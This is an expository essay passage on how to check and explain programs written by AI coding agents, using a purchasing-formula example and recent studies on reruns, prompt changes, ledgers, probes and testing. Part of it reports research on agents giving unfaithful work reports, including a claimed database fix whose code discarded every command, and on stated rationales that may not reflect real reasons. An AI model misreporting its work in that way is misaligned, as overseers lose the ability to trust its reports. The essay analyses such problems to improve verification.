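The analyst then puts each offer to the chat buyer ten times, in separate conversations. If the buyer refuses the first offer nine times and accepts the second nine times, the stated formula is wrong about both. Those results wouldn't prove that the model uses weights of 45 and 55, because it might, for example, refuse almost anything that takes more than nine days.

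Suppose the company trusts the model's stated formula and runs it as code in place of the model. Of the 121 possible offers, the company would now accept eight that the model would probably have refused, and refuse seven that it would probably have accepted. As a result, the company would buy cheaper parts that arrive later. A manager who only counted orders might not notice, because the number of acceptances would only rise from 61 to 62.

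The statement "price has a weight of 0.6" would then be true of the purchasing system, because the company had changed the system to fit it. The model's original report would be no more faithful than before. The company may still prefer the stated formula, especially if its managers approved the chat buyer because of that answer, but it should test the formula as a new policy. Pasting the formula into the model's instructions would be different, because the model would still make each decision and might not follow the formula.

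## Finding out why the generator chose this function

When the coded buyer refuses an offer, its formula completely explains the refusal, but not why the program contains this formula rather than another. If a coding agent wrote the program, the reason depends on how a language model turned a request into code, and the code shows only the result.

### Two programs that pass the same tests

Suppose the company asks a coding agent for a purchasing program. It specifies the weights and the threshold, and asks for a delivery value that runs from 1 for the same day down to 0 for ten days. It attaches a file of last year's orders and three test offers. Nobody mentions deliveries that take longer than ten days. The agent could write either of these programs:

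- The capped program gives every delivery of ten days or longer a value of 0.
- The uncapped program continues the scale below zero, so that 14 days has a value of −0.4.

| Offer | Capped program | Uncapped program |
|---|---|---|
| €130, six days (test) | 0.58, accept | 0.58, accept |
| €160, four days (test) | 0.48, refuse | 0.48, refuse |
| €110, ten days (test) | 0.54, accept | 0.54, accept |
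| €110, 14 days (not tested) | 0.54, accept | 0.38, refuse |

Suppose the agent delivers the capped program. The program's code shows why the company would accept the 14-day offer, but not why the agent added a cap. Programs that compute scores often cap them, and the model may have followed that convention. Or the agent may have added the cap because it found an order in last year's file that took 14 days. The cap may also be due to chance, in which case the agent might write the uncapped program next time.

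### Running the generator again

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. The company can give the agent the same request 20 times in separate sessions. If 17 of the 20 programs have a cap, the agent has a strong tendency to write one. If only 10 do, the choice was close to a coin toss, and there may be no further reason to find.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly for a different purpose: to study zero-shot coordination, in which players have to cooperate with partners they have never met. Each agent wrote programs to play cooperative games, and the finished programs ran without the language model. The researchers did six runs for each model and game. Each run had a two-hour limit and started in a fresh session, with no access to the other runs' programs or results. The researchers also worded each run's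 prompt differently while keeping the task the same.

During a run, the agent could test its program with a copy of that program, but not with programs from other runs. Afterwards, the researchers measured a self-play score from games between copies of one program and a cross-play score from games between programs from different runs. Each pairing played 1,024 games.

In one of the games, Overcooked V2, two players share a kitchen. They gain 20 points for each correct dish and lose 20 for each wrong one. In the two layouts below, only one player can see which dish to make, and the players have no agreed signals for communicating it.

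| Generator | Simple layout, self-play | Simple layout, cross-play | Wide layout, self-play | Wide layout, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks trained by self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

The neural networks developed signals that worked only with their own copies, so they did terribly when paired with networks from other training runs. The coding agents' programs lost almost no performance when paired across runs in the simple layout. In the wide layout, Opus 5's programs lost a good deal, so its runs must have differed in ways that affected how well the programs worked together.

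The runs for the simple layout did not all produce similar programs. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the player who sees the recipe records which ingredient the cook used after each signal and repeats the signals that worked. In another, the player assigns probabilities to several ways the cook might be interpreting the signals, and updates them when the cook starts a dish. Both programs adapt to their partners, so they can work together without containing the same rules.

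Cross-play scores therefore show whether programs are compatible, which is different from being alike. To measure how alike two programs are, a researcher could give them the same recorded situations and count how often they choose the same action, which would be the fidelity of one program to the other.

Six runs are also too few to show everything a generator might write. If an agent writes some unusual kind of program 10% of the time, the chance that six runs include none is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The prompts also differed in wording, so the variation between these runs reflects both the wording and the model's randomness. A company that wants to separate the two would first need to run the same prompt repeatedly.

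When runs do agree, the reason may be that the models saw solutions to these games in training. Chirra and colleagues checked by asking the models about Overcooked V2. Fable 5.1 correctly named all six standard layouts and GPT-6 Astra named none, but both wrote compatible programs. The researchers then designed two new layouts. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play on one, and 81 and 77 on the other. Remembered solutions are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. Chirra and colleagues accept that more general knowledge from training may help separate runs coordinate, but they did not try to measure how much.

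### Changing the prompt

To find out whether last year's orders led the agent to cap the delivery value, the company can remove the file of those orders from the request and run the agent another 20 times. If the number of programs that cap the value falls from 17 to 5, the file matters. A fall from 17 to 14 could easily be chance.

Even the larger fall wouldn't show that the 14-day order was responsible, because removing the file also shortens the request and takes away every other order. A better test would change only the 14-day order, to nine days.

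Chirra and colleagues changed the agents' instructions in two experiments. In one, they told agents to maximize either the self-play score or the score with unknown partners, and adjusted the rule for selecting the final program to match. The model, tools and time limit stayed the same. When the goal was self-play, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with their own copies but lost more with programs from other runs. The small losses in the table above are therefore partly a result of the instructions, and don't show that these models would write compatible programs whatever the goal.

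The other experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Many experienced players follow written conventions about what a hint means. The researchers gave some agents a description of the basic conventions and others only the rules of the game. They paired the agents' programs with a bot that follows those conventions and scores 21.1 when playing with a copy of itself. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 20.0 with the description and 12.1 without it, while Fable 5.1's averaged 20.3 with it and 14.9 without it.

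The change also shows up in particular moves. In three-player games, one convention lets a hint to one player prompt another player to play a card first. GPT-6 Astra's programs began this move in 0.35% of the possible situations without the description and in 43% with it. GPT-6 Astra already knew most of the conventions, earning 85% of the points when the researchers questioned it about them, but this was evidently not enough for its programs to use them.

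The agents with the description also received different instructions, which told them that their partners would follow the conventions. The improvement may come from the description, the instructions or both. The effect also depends on the model, since the same change cut the self-play score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, from 13.8 to 1.5. Hennes and colleagues found a difference between prompts with source code and prompts with summaries, which is the same kind of evidence.

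Researchers can also look for the parts of a prompt that affect a model's prediction. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the smallest part of a prompt that would still make a model predict the same next token (a word or a piece of one). The method starts from an empty prompt and repeatedly adds whichever token most increases the probability of that prediction. A small model that completes Python code depended more on indentation and punctuation than on the logic of the code. The researchers compared the sets of tokens found for this model with explanations from 37 people. On average, only about 7% of the items in either set were in both.

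An explanation can be faithful without being what people expect, so this low overlap doesn't count against the method. A better reason for caution is that a set of tokens that is enough by itself may not be what the model relies on when it has the whole prompt, and another set might be enough too. The researchers also had to retrain the model to handle incomplete prompts, so they were explaining a slightly different model. Finally, the method explains one token at a time, but the decision to cap the delivery value is not in any one token, since the agent could write the cap as an "if", as a call to a "max" function or in several other ways.

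### Ledgers, traces and repair histories

Experiments on prompts show what a choice depends on, but they don't give a reason in words, which a coding agent can easily supply. Chirra and colleagues required their agents to keep an experiment ledger. For each revision of its program, an agent recorded a hypothesis, its test results and its rationale for keeping or rejecting the change. The stated purpose was to make the process interpretable.

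The researchers published summaries of two consecutive entries by Fable 5.1 for the simple layout in the table above. According to the first, the agent wrote alternative partners and found that some couldn't interpret its program's signals. It then made the program switch to a different signal when the cook did nothing or used the wrong ingredient. According to the second, it tested partners that moved at half speed to see whether they triggered unnecessary switches. It also limited how many dishes the cook would deliver without receiving a signal, and decided to keep the change.

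Parts of such a ledger are easy to check. One of Fable 5.1's published programs for this layout does switch signals after 20 steps without a response, as the first entry describes. The agent's reason for keeping the later change is harder to check. The official self-play score was 180 in both entries, so it was no reason to prefer either version. With one of the alternative partners, the change lowered the score from 165 to 153.1. With a partner that never signals, the program scored −3.8 after the change, but the summary doesn't include the earlier score. The entry records the agent's decision to keep the change, but a reader can't tell what the decision was based on.

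A researcher could test the stated rationale by altering a result in the agent's notes, such as replacing 153.1 with 53.1, and repeatedly rerunning the agent from the point just before its decision. If the agent still decided to keep the change each time, that result probably had little influence on the decision.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, make a stronger claim for a method that learns programs from examples. One of their tasks is to recognize prime numbers of 100 digits from 200 labeled examples. The method works as follows:

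1. Show a language model 100 of the examples, and have it write up to five programs.
2. Run each program on the other 100 examples, without telling the model the results.
3. Keep the program with the fewest errors.

Singhal and colleagues write that this makes both the learned program and the learning process transparent. This is true of step 3. If the method keeps the fourth program rather than the second, it does so because the fourth made fewer errors, and anyone can rerun both to confirm it. If two programs tie, the method keeps whichever the model wrote first. If the model had written both of the company's programs and neither made an error, the order in which it wrote them would have decided whether late deliveries counted against a supplier.

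Step 1 is much less transparent, because the error counts don't show why the model wrote these five programs and not others. Singhal and colleagues offer a GPT-5-Thinking reasoning trace from ChatGPT's web interface. It begins with simple rules about digits, moves on to remainders after division, and ends with Miller–Rabin, a standard test for primes. A reader can rerun the simple rules and confirm that they fail, but the trace doesn't establish what led the model from one idea to the next. Primality might have been among the model's hypotheses from the beginning, even though it tried simpler rules first.

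The reasons in the ledger and the trace are therefore both self-reports. In each case the same model makes the choice and writes the explanation, and nothing outside the model checks that the stated reasons led to the choice. The explanations may well be accurate, but we would need separate evidence to know, as with the weights that models report for their own decisions.

Agents can be wrong even about what they did, which is easier to report correctly than why they did it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed the setup of a database, but the routine it had written discarded every database command.

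It helps to separate an agent's text from records made by other software. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) does this by comparing the plan and final report an agent wrote with a log of the tools it used. A company can read a ledger the same way, trusting the test results its own software logged and treating the rationale as a claim.

TraceCoder, a system by Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), builds this separation into its records. Language models write a program and tests for it, and the system repairs the program whenever a test fails. For every piece of code that changes, TraceCoder stores the test that failed and the program's output. It takes these directly from the software that ran the test, so the language models can't alter them. It also stores a model's explanation of the problem, which is still a self-report.

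These records cover only the code that changed after a failed test, which was 20.7% of the pieces in one set of programs and 30% in another. The rest have no recorded reason. Alssadi and colleagues interpret a piece without a record as code that the model got right the first time, but the tests may never have exercised it. The cap on the delivery value would have no record, because the program passed all three of the company's tests on the first attempt.

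Even when a record links a change to a failed test, the test may not be the whole explanation. Alssadi and colleagues describe a calculator program that used Python's built-in "eval" function until it failed a test of 3 + 4 × 2. A 32-line parser then replaced "eval", and the history links every line of it to that test. The recorded failure was an answer of 14 instead of 11, but "eval" gives 11, so the failure can't be a good reason to replace it. The paper also mentions that the model doing the repair had banned "eval" as a security policy, which seems a likelier reason. The researchers call their case studies illustrative rather than exact, so this mismatch may be an error in the write-up. The example still shows how a record can link a change to the event just before it without giving the actual reason.

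Some of the automatically written tests also expected wrong answers. If a line of code is there because of a mistaken test, the record will correctly show why it is there, but that doesn't justify the line.

### What probes reveal

Another approach is to examine the model while it works. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They recorded two open-weight models over 22,714 runs on 1,231 programming tasks. At each moment, a probe used 2,048 numbers from the model's internal activity to predict whether the current code had some property, such as passing all its tests. The researchers trained and tested the probes on different tasks.

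The probes' accuracy was measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The best AUC for detecting when code passes all its tests was 0.83, so if we pick one moment when the code was correct and another when it wasn't, the probe scores the correct one higher 83% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

Other probes predicted whether the code would be correct some number of steps later, where a step is one action by the agent, such as reading a file or running a test. For one model, the AUC for the current code was about 0.77 on one set of tasks and 0.82 on another. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the code 25 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues conclude that agents represent programs they have not yet written.

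Simpler explanations may account for part of this. The typical run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the code 25 steps ahead was probably often the same as the current code. A probe might also detect that a task is easy, and an easy task is more likely to end in correct code whatever the agent has planned. This would fit with predictions staying slightly better than chance even 50 steps ahead.

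The probes predict whether code works, but they don't show why it was written a particular way. Both of the company's programs pass their tests, so a probe for passing tests couldn't distinguish them. Someone could train a new probe to predict whether the agent will cap the delivery value. If it succeeded before the agent had written the line, that would be evidence that the choice was already settled, but the reason would remain unknown.

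A probe can also detect information the model never uses. Silva and colleagues say that "decodability is not causality" and leave the causal test to future work. That test would involve changing the model's internal activity in the direction the probe responds to and seeing whether the model's next edit changes. A company that rents a closed model can't use a probe or run this test, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

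### Does the reason matter once the function has passed its checks?

This evidence takes a lot of work to collect and is rarely conclusive, and the company may not need it. Singhal and colleagues argue that with their method, the language model "need not be trusted as a predictor". It only has to write one good program among several, and testing on held-out examples will identify it. Anyone who doubts the model's reasoning about primes can therefore ignore it and test the program. If one of five programs gets all 100 held-out examples right, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 4.5% of similar cases. When GPT-5-Thinking could run code while it worked, the selected programs were right on all 10,000 further examples in 10 of 13 tasks.

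A proof depends even less on the author. The proof that the formula never accepts an offer above €184 holds whether a programmer, a coding agent or a random search wrote the formula. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, take a similar view of programs that language models write for data analysis. When a model produces source code instead of results, they write, "the code itself becomes the explanation", because an analyst can read, test and correct it.

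This argument's weakness is that a proof covers only the property someone thought to state. The €184 limit holds for both the capped and uncapped programs, since they differ only on deliveries of more than ten days. The company could prove the limit and still not know how its program treats late deliveries.

Tests have a similar gap when the inputs that matter are rare. Suppose a program decides wrongly in 0.1% of cases. The chance that n random tests include at least one of these cases is

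1 − 0.999ⁿ

For this chance to be at least 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. With 100 tests, as in the method by Singhal and colleagues, the chance is under 10%. With 1,024 games, as in the study by Chirra and colleagues, it is about 64%. Even if the fault occurs during testing, it would be hard to notice in an average score, which would fall by only 0.18 if one game in a thousand scored 0 instead of 180.

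The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the cases the program will handle, and that someone knows the right answer to each test. Three thousand random offers with deliveries of up to ten days would never distinguish the company's two programs. The primality program may have a much rarer fault. Some implementations of the Miller–Rabin test mistake certain composite numbers for primes, and these numbers are so uncommon that 10,000 random examples would almost certainly include none of them.

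The generator's reasons can help here because they suggest what to test. If the agent's ledger mentions a 14-day order in last year's file, the company can try one offer with a 14-day delivery and discover a question it had never considered. The ledger doesn't have to be faithful for this to work. The test is just as informative if the agent capped the value out of habit and invented the story about the order. A ledger is more dangerous when it reassures the company, because an entry stating that the agent has dealt with late deliveries might persuade the company not to test them.

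The generator's reasons matter more when someone regenerates or extends the function. In the system that Pawlak and colleagues describe, a language model receives a description of a table, such as its column names and the range of each column, but not the table itself. It writes a program, which the user's computer runs and then stores for later tables of the same form. Their example is a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife. The program adds up the costs for each species, and Canada geese have the highest total, $15.4 million over 190 strikes.

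Before reusing the program, the system checks that the columns it needs are present. If someone has renamed one, the check fails and the language model repairs the program. The repaired program is a new choice by the generator, so it may differ from the old one in other ways. If the costs have changed from dollars to thousands of dollars, the check still passes and the totals are wrong by a factor of a thousand, as Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge.

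The program also counts an empty cost as zero, which makes no difference to a total. But suppose a user asks the model to extend it to the average cost per strike. For Canada geese, that would be about $81,000 counting the zeros. If half of the 190 reports had no cost, the average over the rest would be about $162,000. The extended program should keep the zeros if an empty cost means that there was no damage, but not if the model added them only to keep the addition from failing.

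Regeneration can do more damage when programs have to work together. Opus 5's programs for the wide kitchen layout averaged 209 points when paired with copies of themselves and 120 when paired with programs from other runs. So someone who ran two copies of one program and then regenerated only one could expect to lose about 90 points, even though each program would still do well with a copy of itself.

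The user of the wildlife program can find out what an empty cost means in these reports and put that in the request, without knowing the model's reason for the zeros. The company can do the same for late deliveries. If it decides to treat 14 days like 10, it can say so in the request and add the €110 offer with a 14-day delivery to its tests. Any program that passes will then accept that offer, so the company won't need to know why the first one did.

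This works only for choices that somebody has noticed. A good way to find others is to have the agent write the program several times and run the versions on a wide range of offers, including ones far outside the original tests. Where the versions give different results, the request probably left something unspecified. Even if the results all match, the versions may share an assumption that the company would reject, so someone who knows the purchasing department should also look at the unusual offers.
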